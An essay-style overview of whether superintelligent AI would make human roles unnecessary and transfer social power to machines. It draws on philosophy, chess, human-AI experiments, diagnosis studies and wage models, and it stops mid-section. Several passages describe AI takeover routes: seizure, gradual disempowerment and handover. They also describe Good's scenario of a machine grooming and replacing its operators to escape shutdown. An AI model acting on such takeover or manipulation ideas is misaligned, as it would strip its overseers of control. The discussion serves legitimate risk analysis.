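# Whether human roles disappear once AI becomes superintelligent, and whether social power passes to machines

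## Superintelligence, human roles and social power: the terms of the question

People shape their societies mostly through the roles they hold, as workers, voters, owners, officials, soldiers or parents. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does parts of these roles, and several companies are trying to build systems that would outdo people at nearly all of the intellectual work involved. Would human roles disappear once such systems exist? And would social power, the ability to shape what other people and institutions do through work, money, votes, law, force or persuasion, then pass to the machines? These questions need separate answers, because a country could lose most of its paid jobs and keep its elections, or keep all its officials while software made the decisions. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), Will Marshall judged that the world was nearing a point where key decisions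 could pass from humans to machines.

### Superintelligence and the roles people hold

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included social skills and general wisdom, so the term covers persuading, negotiating and managing as well as mathematics. His definition requires a wide margin over people, but a narrow one may be enough for questions about roles, since an employer choosing between two candidates mainly cares which is better.

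In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain that writers often use "superintelligence" interchangeably with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "ultraintelligence". AGI is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, though not necessarily better than an expert. "Ultraintelligence" is an older word, which El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reserve for a system that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own design.

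All these terms describe ability. They leave open whether a system has its own aims, feelings, a body or legal standing. A program could know more law than any living judge and still have no right to sit as a judge.

An AI partner is an AI system that shares a task or a decision with a person, whether as an adviser, an agent that carries out work, or something like a colleague. How a much better partner affects the person's position depends on the kind of role. People hold a skill-based role, such as translator or analyst, because they do the work well enough, so anyone or anything that does it better is a direct rival. A status-based role, such as voter, parent or Olympic athlete, is defined partly by being held by a human. A program that knew a great deal about politics still couldn't vote unless a legislature changed the law. Many roles combine the two kinds. A judge, for example, needs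 skill in finding and applying the law, but the parties may also care that a person answerable to the public decides their case.

### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes two senses of "power". "Power over" is roughly the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales concentrates on one part of this capacity, the ability to build a good life by finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing something meaningful.

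The distinction matters because AI systems could become very powerful without making people powerless. One party can gain "power to" without anyone losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. Arguments that AI will acquire power are mostly about "power to", because money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. People lose out only if something more happens, for example if the systems take resources that people need or use their abilities to control people.

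Having power over people does not always wrong them. A good basketball coach directs the team with its consent and for its benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others, and names two further harms. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, whether humans would have exercised that influence democratically or through a dictatorship.

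People could lose power over others but keep the power to run their own lives. Bales imagines humanity retaining most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth run their own affairs and live well, but have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. This could happen if the AI systems care a little about human welfare, or if people hold weapons destructive enough to make Earth not worth taking. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, and suspects that the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks the outcome is.

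Bales is cautious about how likely the most radical outcomes are. They require AI systems whose goals reach far across time and space, together with a human failure to control those goals, and Bales finds the existing arguments for such claims speculative. But Bales examines only AI systems that actively seize power, so this caution gives much less reason to doubt slower processes in which nobody seizes power.

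### What people could lose, and how

People often use one name for four different losses, and an imaginary city planning office shows how they differ. Suppose an AI system drafts the city's plans better than the planners do, and the city dismisses the planners. They have lost their jobs, but the elected council has kept its authority, because it still reads the plans, argues about them and sends some back.

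If the plans become too complex for any councillor to assess, and the council approves every plan it receives, the councillors keep their seats and salaries but lose their real authority. The council then has nominal control, which is formal authority over a decision without the knowledge, time or means to change it. Effective control includes all three.

The council might notice this and want its authority back. Its success would depend on whether anyone in the city still knows how to draw up a plan, and on whether the city could run for a month without the system. Losing the ability to take authority back is worse than losing authority, because it makes a mistake permanent. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1970 how this might happen even with a power switch within reach. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, favour older men who did not fear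 for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

Extinction is a separate matter from loss of authority, since people could lose all authority and live on for millennia. Bales nevertheless connects the two in both directions. Extinction would end nearly all human influence, and losing influence would remove a safeguard against extinction, because the people who now make many of the decisions care whether humanity survives.

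Authority can go by three routes, which differ in who acts:

- In a seizure, AI systems take power against human wishes. This is the older picture, and the one Bales analyses.
- In gradual disempowerment, nobody takes anything: people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, a process that Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think could end in catastrophe without any sudden leap in AI ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with the rapid takeovers of earlier writing.
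- In a handover, people transfer the direction of society on purpose to AI systems they believe to be benevolent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, publicly rejected the idea in November 2026, as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported.

A defence against one route may do nothing about another. Making AI systems obedient would help to prevent a seizure, but employers can still use obedient systems to replace people one role at a time. People who argue for a handover assume that the systems mean well, which those who warn of a seizure usually deny.

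### The supersession argument

Four premises make up the argument that a sufficiently good AI partner makes the human unnecessary, first in single tasks and eventually in positions of power.

1. AI becomes better than any person at each part of a role.
2. Keeping the human then costs something, in wages, delay or mistakes, and adds nothing.
3. Competition removes whoever keeps the human. Firms, armies and governments that go on relying on people lose to those that do not.
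4. Power follows the role. People who no longer do the work, give the advice or take the decision lose the influence that came with it.

If all four premises hold for most roles, social power passes to AI systems whether or not anyone wanted it to. Each premise needs separate testing, because evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. A trial in which AI diagnoses patients more accurately than doctors do supports premise 1 for that task, but it leaves premise 2 open, since a doctor working with the AI might do better than the AI alone. That would be complementarity, in which human and machine together outperform either alone. Only experiments can show how often complementarity persists when the gap in ability is large.

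Premise 1 does not extend to roles in which being human is part of the job. Premise 3 assumes that rivals are free to replace their people. If a law requires every bank to have a person approve each loan, no bank under that law gains by dropping its human approvers, though a foreign bank might. Premise 4 does not apply to all power, because some power never depended on doing the work. For example, a shareholder who has not worked for decades can still vote to remove a board.

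This argument is also in tension with the fear of machine rule. An AI system has a reason to control people if their labour is useful to it or their resistance could hurt it. Bales points out that a sufficiently capable system might have little to gain from the labour and little to fear from the resistance, so domination would be a danger mainly in a middle range of ability. If premises 1 and 2 are true without exception, human labour is worth nothing to the machines, which removes one motive for commanding people and, as Bales also notes, one motive for not harming them. Taken to its end, the supersession argument leads more naturally to AI systems ignoring people than governing them.

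### Early versions of the idea

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, argued much of this case in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. In his view, people breed machines and select them for usefulness, which takes the place of natural selection among plants and animals. In time humans would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought people might be better off, since the machines would treat them kindly because they depended on them for food, repair and reproduction. He closes by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, the servitude has begun. The tone makes it hard to tell how serious he was. He developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country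 that has destroyed its machines, and recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book to be written.

A century later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider put the hopeful case for partnership between people and computers. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described an informal record he had kept of his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on preparing to think, which meant looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was poor. He proposed that computers do this kind of work while people set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results.

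Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but expected only a "fairly long interim" before then in which people and computers would work together. A study group on Air Force research had guessed that machines would do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He had also noticed that in some systems the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, which he did not consider symbiosis.

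Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) removed the dependence on which Butler had rested his hopes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay on what might follow. In a 1959 text excerpted in lukeprog's timeline, Good had already written that people would no longer need to work, and that the result might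 be a utopia or their extermination. The timeline also includes an early form of premise 3, a 1966 prediction by an author named Cade that major nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to nations that had already done so.

### AI ability in December 2026

No AI system met the definition of superintelligence in December 2026, though the best came close to it or passed it in some fields. AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the strongest public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Results were more mixed across ordinary paid work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project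 at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Developers also had only imperfect methods for alignment, or making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend.

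## Whether a person improves the work of a more capable AI

A person can still correct an AI system that is better than they are at a task, just as a passenger who drives badly may notice a cyclist whom the driver has missed. The supersession argument's conclusion, that the person adds nothing worth their cost, therefore does not follow automatically from the AI being better. Whether people help in this way depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how they behave when a machine advises them.

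### How much weight a weaker estimate deserves

Suppose a person and an AI system each estimate the price of a house, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let h and a be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the AI's errors. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

A combined estimate gives the person's figure a weight w and the AI's figure the remaining 1 − w. Its average squared error is w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

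w = (a² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

If the person's error is 10, the AI's is 2 and the errors are independent, the best weight on the person's estimate is 4/104, or about 4%. The combined error is then about 1.96 instead of 2. So a person whose error is five times the AI's still helps, but only by about 2%, and a modest salary or a short delay could easily outweigh that gain.

The gain is also easy to lose, because giving the person's figure a weight above about 8% makes the combination worse than the AI alone. A plain average of the two figures has an error of about 5.1. To be useful, people would have to know how much less accurate they are than the AI and defer to it almost completely.

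Correlated errors make the person's estimate less useful. At r = 0.2, the numerator of the formula is zero, so the best weight on the person's estimate is also zero. This happens whenever r equals a/h, so the better the AI, the less correlation it takes to make the person's estimate useless. If the AI's error fell to 1, a correlation of 0.1 would be enough.

At still higher correlations, the best weight for the person's figure is negative. With r = 0.5 it is about −7%, and the error falls to 1.89. The person's figure is informative again, but only because it helps to reveal an error that the person and the AI share, and the best estimate moves the AI's answer slightly away from the person's. Few people would think that someone whose figure is used this way has a say in the decision.

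The formula applies the same weight to every case. Someone who could tell which cases the AI gets wrong would do much better by overruling it in those and deferring to it in the rest. Experiments can measure how well people do this.

### Overlapping information and the point of automation

Two judges' errors often correlate because they have looked at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this, in which there are many small clues about an unknown quantity. The person has seen some of the clues, the AI has seen some, and each reports the average of what they have seen. A more capable AI is one that has seen more clues. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen.

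In the house example, an AI with a fifth of the person's error has 25 times as many clues. If those clues include everything the person knows, the correlation between the AI's errors and the person's is exactly 0.2, the value at which the person's estimate gets zero weight.

A perfectly rational person would allow for any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, so AI advice could never make their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues therefore treat the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. The misuse they study is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on a scan and learns that the AI also suspects a tumour. If the AI relied on the same shadow, the doctor has one piece of evidence but may count it twice and become too confident.

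The model gives two thresholds for the AI's ability. Above the first, AI advice improves the person's decisions. Above the second, the AI does better alone than the person does with its advice. Complementarity therefore requires an AI whose ability lies between the two. The table shows the thresholds, calculated from the formulas of Amin and colleagues, for a case in which the person's evidence is as informative as what was known beforehand.

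| Overlap | AI advice starts to help the person when the AI has | The AI alone does best when it has |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any evidence at all | more than 2.6 times the person's evidence |
| 45% | any evidence at all | more than 1.5 times |
| 67% | more than 0.7 times the person's evidence | more than 1.1 times |
| 85% | more than 1.4 times, when the AI alone is already better | more than 1.0 times |

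At 67% overlap, a person and an AI working together outperform either one alone only when their abilities are nearly equal. Above 75% overlap, they never do better together, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues' equations imply that, once an AI is very capable, a person it advises does better than the AI alone only if roughly half or more of what the person knows is new to the AI. If more than half of the person's evidence stays permanently out of the AI's reach, perhaps because nobody records it, the AI never crosses the second threshold, however much it learns from other sources. Amin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep misusing it in the same way.

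The model is theoretical and uses no data, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real occupations to future work. It also overstates human ability in one respect, because it assumes the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

### Chess, where the machines pulled ahead first

Chess players have tested partnerships with computers for longer than almost anyone. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the machines may have cancelled out his advantage in calculation, though ten games are too few to be sure.

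In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Kasparov said their skill at querying the programs and comparing the results made up for their weaker chess. Teams of people and computers also did better than programs playing alone, eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion.

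In 2005, an operator could still recognise kinds of position that chess programs misjudged, but programmers steadily removed those weaknesses, and the human contribution shrank. By the late 2010s, free programs on ordinary computers were rated several hundred points above the world champion, and overruling one at normal playing speeds was usually a mistake.

Human help has probably lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation permits computer assistance. The players choose openings, decide which variations the programs should search most deeply and compare the results. Their contribution is hard to measure because nearly all top-level games now end in draws, and the programs might have drawn without them.

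So complementarity survived for some years after the machine became the better player, and then faded as its remaining weaknesses disappeared. The date is uncertain, because teams differed in hardware and preparation and nobody ran the tournaments as controlled experiments. Chess is also unusually favourable to machines, since both sides see the whole board and the rules define winning. Players have no private information, and nobody needs to ask them what they want. (People still enjoy playing each other, but that is a different role.)

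Players called these teams "centaurs", and the word has since spread to management. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, uses it for arrangements in which a person frames the problem and makes the decisions with AI's help. In a "Minotaur" arrangement, the AI drives the work while people supervise and handle exceptions. Jadad warns that an organisation can drift from one to the other while its job titles and signatures stay the same. The far end of the spectrum consists of tasks in which any human participation makes the result worse because people react too slowly, such as high-speed trading and some cyber defence. Jadad is classifying arrangements, and allows that they may not differ consistently in performance.

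### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early collection of evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

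On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one research project show the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

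| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People classifying birds could recognise many of the AI's mistakes, but people reading hotel reviews could not, and they lost four points of accuracy by overruling it. If this explanation is right, people become less able to correct an AI as they become less able to match its performance, which would make it harder to supervise a superintelligent AI by spotting its errors.

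In more than 95% of the cases behind this result, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average effect was also positive but uncertain for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), and clearly negative for decisions (g = −0.27). The evidence therefore counts mainly against having a weaker human judge a stronger machine's complete answer.

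The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because choosing the better of two scores in each experiment tends to favour a score that luck has raised. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the experiments where AI was stronger.

Most of those systems predated modern chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The shortfall was smaller when the most unusual experiments were excluded (g = −0.20).

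Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. They asked whether AI helps people, which is a sensible question for an employer who has already decided to keep its staff, but the answer cannot show whether the employer needs them.

Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That association may be due to chance, since they ran many such comparisons without correcting for the number, or to other differences between the experiments. Their automated method may also have introduced errors, although a second AI system found no wrong figures in the 30 papers it checked. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

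People can worsen the results of a good AI adviser by trusting it when it is wrong or by discounting it when it is right, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. In other work, radiologists gave too little weight to correct advice. Better AI can make the first mistake worse. Recruiters with a high-quality system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect.

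### Diagnosis in 2026

Medicine is a harder test because doctors train for years and their mistakes can harm patients. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that runs a panel of AI "doctors" who propose and debate diagnoses. They also choose further tests, weighing what each might reveal against its cost.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

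The physicians were at a disadvantage on the hardest cases. 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch's point that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still 33 points. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

These figures are strong evidence that AI can beat generalists at diagnosis, but they are not strong evidence that a doctor adds nothing. The earlier experiments suggest that a generalist with the final say would lower MAI-DxO's score, while a specialist might raise it in some cases.

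Earlier in the year, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess had tested an OpenAI model partly on real emergency patients, using the information available at three points between arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model matched and often outperformed the doctors.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that AI models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the facts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But more than 80% of the time, the models failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms early on. A doctor could handle that open-ended first stage and leave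 the rest to the AI.

This division of labour may not last. MAI-DxO did well even though it had to gather information step by step. The two studies scored different things, so they do not directly contradict each other, but MAI-DxO's result makes it risky to base a permanent human role on a weakness of GPT-5.

### Independent errors and the loss of skill

In the house example, a weaker partner was most useful when its errors were independent. People learn from their bodies, families and working lives, so they may well make different errors from a machine. But an employer who wants a second opinion could buy another AI system instead. If it is as accurate as the first, averaging the two systems' estimates works better than combining the first system's estimate with the person's, unless the correlation between the systems' errors is above about 0.92. It could be that high, since developers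 use similar data and methods, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that even models from different families may make similar mistakes. People would then be valuable as a check on errors that all the machines share.

People's errors also become less independent of the AI's as they use it. Someone who reads the AI's answer before forming an opinion no longer gives a separate estimate. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe workers who gradually lose confidence in their own expertise and accept AI conclusions because they sound logical. Asking people to record a judgement before seeing the AI's would preserve some independence, but would take time on every case, including the great majority in which the AI was right.

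Relying on AI can also weaken a person's skill, which Ahmed and colleagues call capability erosion. Workers who hand over routine tasks stop practising them, and later find it harder to assess a situation alone or step in when the system fails. In the house example, if the person's error doubled from 10 to 20, the best weight for their estimate would fall from about 4% to 1%, and a correlation of only 0.1 would make the estimate useless. Each loss of skill therefore makes further reliance look more reasonable.

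How fast this happens is much less certain. Ahmed and colleagues reviewed research from several fields but did not measure the decline themselves. The large collections of experiments do not show its speed either, because they compare performance on a task without tracking skills over time. They may also overstate what people will contribute in future, since many participants learned their skills before capable AI was available.

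### Private information and people's own wishes

A person may know something the AI does not. For example, a nurse might notice that a patient who says he is fine has stopped eating. Even a little independent evidence can change a decision that depends on passing a threshold. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which might justify treatment when a single flag would not.

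This advantage shrinks as cameras, sensors and written records give AI systems access to more of what people see. It may last longest where people refuse to let machines observe them, or where information passes only between people who trust each other. But having private information does not by itself justify making a person the decision-maker. The nurse can tell the AI what she noticed and let it decide. She would then be a useful witness, but with less authority than if she made the decision herself.

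A person can still contribute knowledge of their own wishes. An AI may know far more than a patient about the effects of two treatments, but the patient still has to say whether six more months of life are worth constant nausea. But *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often struggle to state their goals, which makes it harder to design AI that serves them. A system with years of data on someone's choices might predict their next choice better than they could.

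A better prediction would not make the person unnecessary, though. People sometimes settle what they want only by deciding, and they can reject a prediction that fitted everything they had done before. The patient's choice is right partly because the patient made it. This could remain true however capable AI became, as long as it did not shape the wishes it was supposed to serve.

The need to know what people want protects fewer roles than it might seem to, because the wishes that count are usually those of the people the work serves. In the imaginary city from the previous section, residents would still have to say whether they wanted a park or more housing, but the need to consult them wouldn't be a reason to keep the city's planners.

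## What happens to paid human work

A person who cannot improve any of an AI system's answers may still be worth paying, because the system cannot spend the same hour on two jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage and usually credit it to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain trade between countries. It is the main economic objection to the second premise of the supersession argument, that a human who is worse at every part of a role adds nothing.

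### Trade with a better partner

Suppose a firm has one AI system and one employee, each available for ten hours a day. The firm has to check 50 sets of accounts a day and can sell as many designs as it produces.

| | Designs per hour | Sets of accounts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 |
| Employee | 1 | 2 |

Working alone, the AI would spend five hours checking the 50 sets of accounts and produce 100 designs in the other five. If the employee spends the day on accounts, she checks 20 sets. The AI finishes the remaining 30 in three hours and produces 140 designs in the other seven. Her work adds 40 designs a day, even though she is no better than the AI at either task.

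The gain arises because the employee gives up less design work than the AI does to check the same accounts. In the time each takes to check one set, the AI could produce two designs and she could produce half of one, so she has the comparative advantage in accounts. If she had spent the day designing, she would have added only ten designs.

All this depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the firm could run a second copy of the system for free, the employee would add very little.

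### The ceiling on wages

The employee takes an hour to do accounts that the AI could do in 12 minutes. If AI time rents for $100 an hour, those 12 minutes cost $20, so no firm would pay her $25. If the rent falls to $10 an hour, her wage cannot stay above $2 an hour. She still frees the AI to make 40 more designs a day, but designs have become cheap too.

When a machine can replicate an hour of someone's work for $2, competition pushes the wage to $2 or less, however large the gains from trade are. Contracts and habit can delay this, and some customers will pay extra for work because a human does it. But *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage itself implies nothing about the level of wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

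The ceiling can drop quickly. In *Economic impact of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $26 to replicate today would cost $2 after one year. The estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for most paid work. The ceiling could also rise if AI time became more valuable in other uses.

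### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines take on more tasks. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any given time, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, while people can do tasks of any complexity. The tasks are complements, meaning that extra output of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. People therefore earn a premium for the tasks that machines can't yet do.

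Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the amount of labour. Labour earns more than capital as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

When there are more workers than are needed for the tasks that only people can do, some must compete with machines. A unit of labour then earns only as much as a unit of capital.

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the switch happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines reach 91%. High and rising wages are therefore weak evidence that a collapse is far away.

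Investment has the opposite effect, because more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate the race between automation and investment in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The human-only share shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
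| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

With the model's parameter values, the wage after a collapse works out to about 36% of its starting level. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year.

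Faster automation helps workers up to a point. If some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that wages grow fastest when the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by about 9% a year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse permanently.

Even the business-as-usual result no longer holds if a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, accounts for 10% of output. Wages then peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour no longer earns a premium, although people still have tasks that no machine can do.

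### When computing can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks might include energy production, logistics and science, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases.

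It would eventually be worth using computers for the bottleneck work too, even though Ricardo's principle might suggest that people would keep some of it for themselves. The number of people limits how much of it they can do, and this shortage would become more expensive as the rest of the economy grew. People may carry on doing the work alongside the machines, or move to supplementary work that isn't worth automating.

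If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AI could do everything, computing and human skill made each other more productive. In this formula they merely add up. Someone whose work would take h units of computing to replicate earns A × h. People who do supplementary work that remains unautomated earn less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

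The labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, is then H/(Q + H). If there are equal amounts of computing and human work, workers receive half of all income. When there is 99 times as much computing as human work, they receive 1%, even if no wage has fallen. Restrepo concludes that the share approaches zero and that most income goes to the owners of computing.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But AI systems may need much less computing than a brain for the same job. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million advanced AI agents at once, or billions of less demanding ones.

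Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it, where "before" means an economy that uses no computing at all. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI and go back to producing as before. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse, which is measured from a different starting point. In their model, too, wages after full automation are no lower than in an economy without automation. Neither result guarantees wages as high as today's, which existing machines have already helped to raise.

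The people in the AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that this weakens the guarantee, but expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even if workers gain as a group, many could end up worse off. If advances in software limit how fast automation spreads, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that had kept their skill scarce. If computing power is the limit, pay changes more gradually.

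Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. In Restrepo's model, if AI also does scientific research, better technology keeps raising the output from each unit of computing, and production workers' wages grow without limit while their share of income shrinks towards zero.

### Lasting high pay or wages below subsistence

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case that good jobs could survive. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. In one of his examples, an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor $200, but the same computing could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using a fifth of it to match the human doctor would give up $400 of engineering for $200 of medicine, so the human keeps the job. Smith adds that people in a very rich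 society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith rejects the objection that computing will become too cheap for this to matter, arguing that a richer society will always find more uses for AI, so AI's time will become more valuable without limit. Restrepo's model only partly supports this argument. In the model, the value of a unit of computing keeps rising only if technology keeps improving. If technology is fixed, the value falls towards a constant as the supply of computing grows.

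When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he was describing a possibility that depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, because people don't need chips to live, but they do need energy, and AI owners could bid up its price until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

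Matthew Barnett considers the bad outcome more likely than not in the long run. In early 2025 he argued, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett treats AI that can do any job as an enormous addition to the labour supply. In his formula, output is

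Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

where L is labour including AI, K is capital, W is land and A is now the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1.

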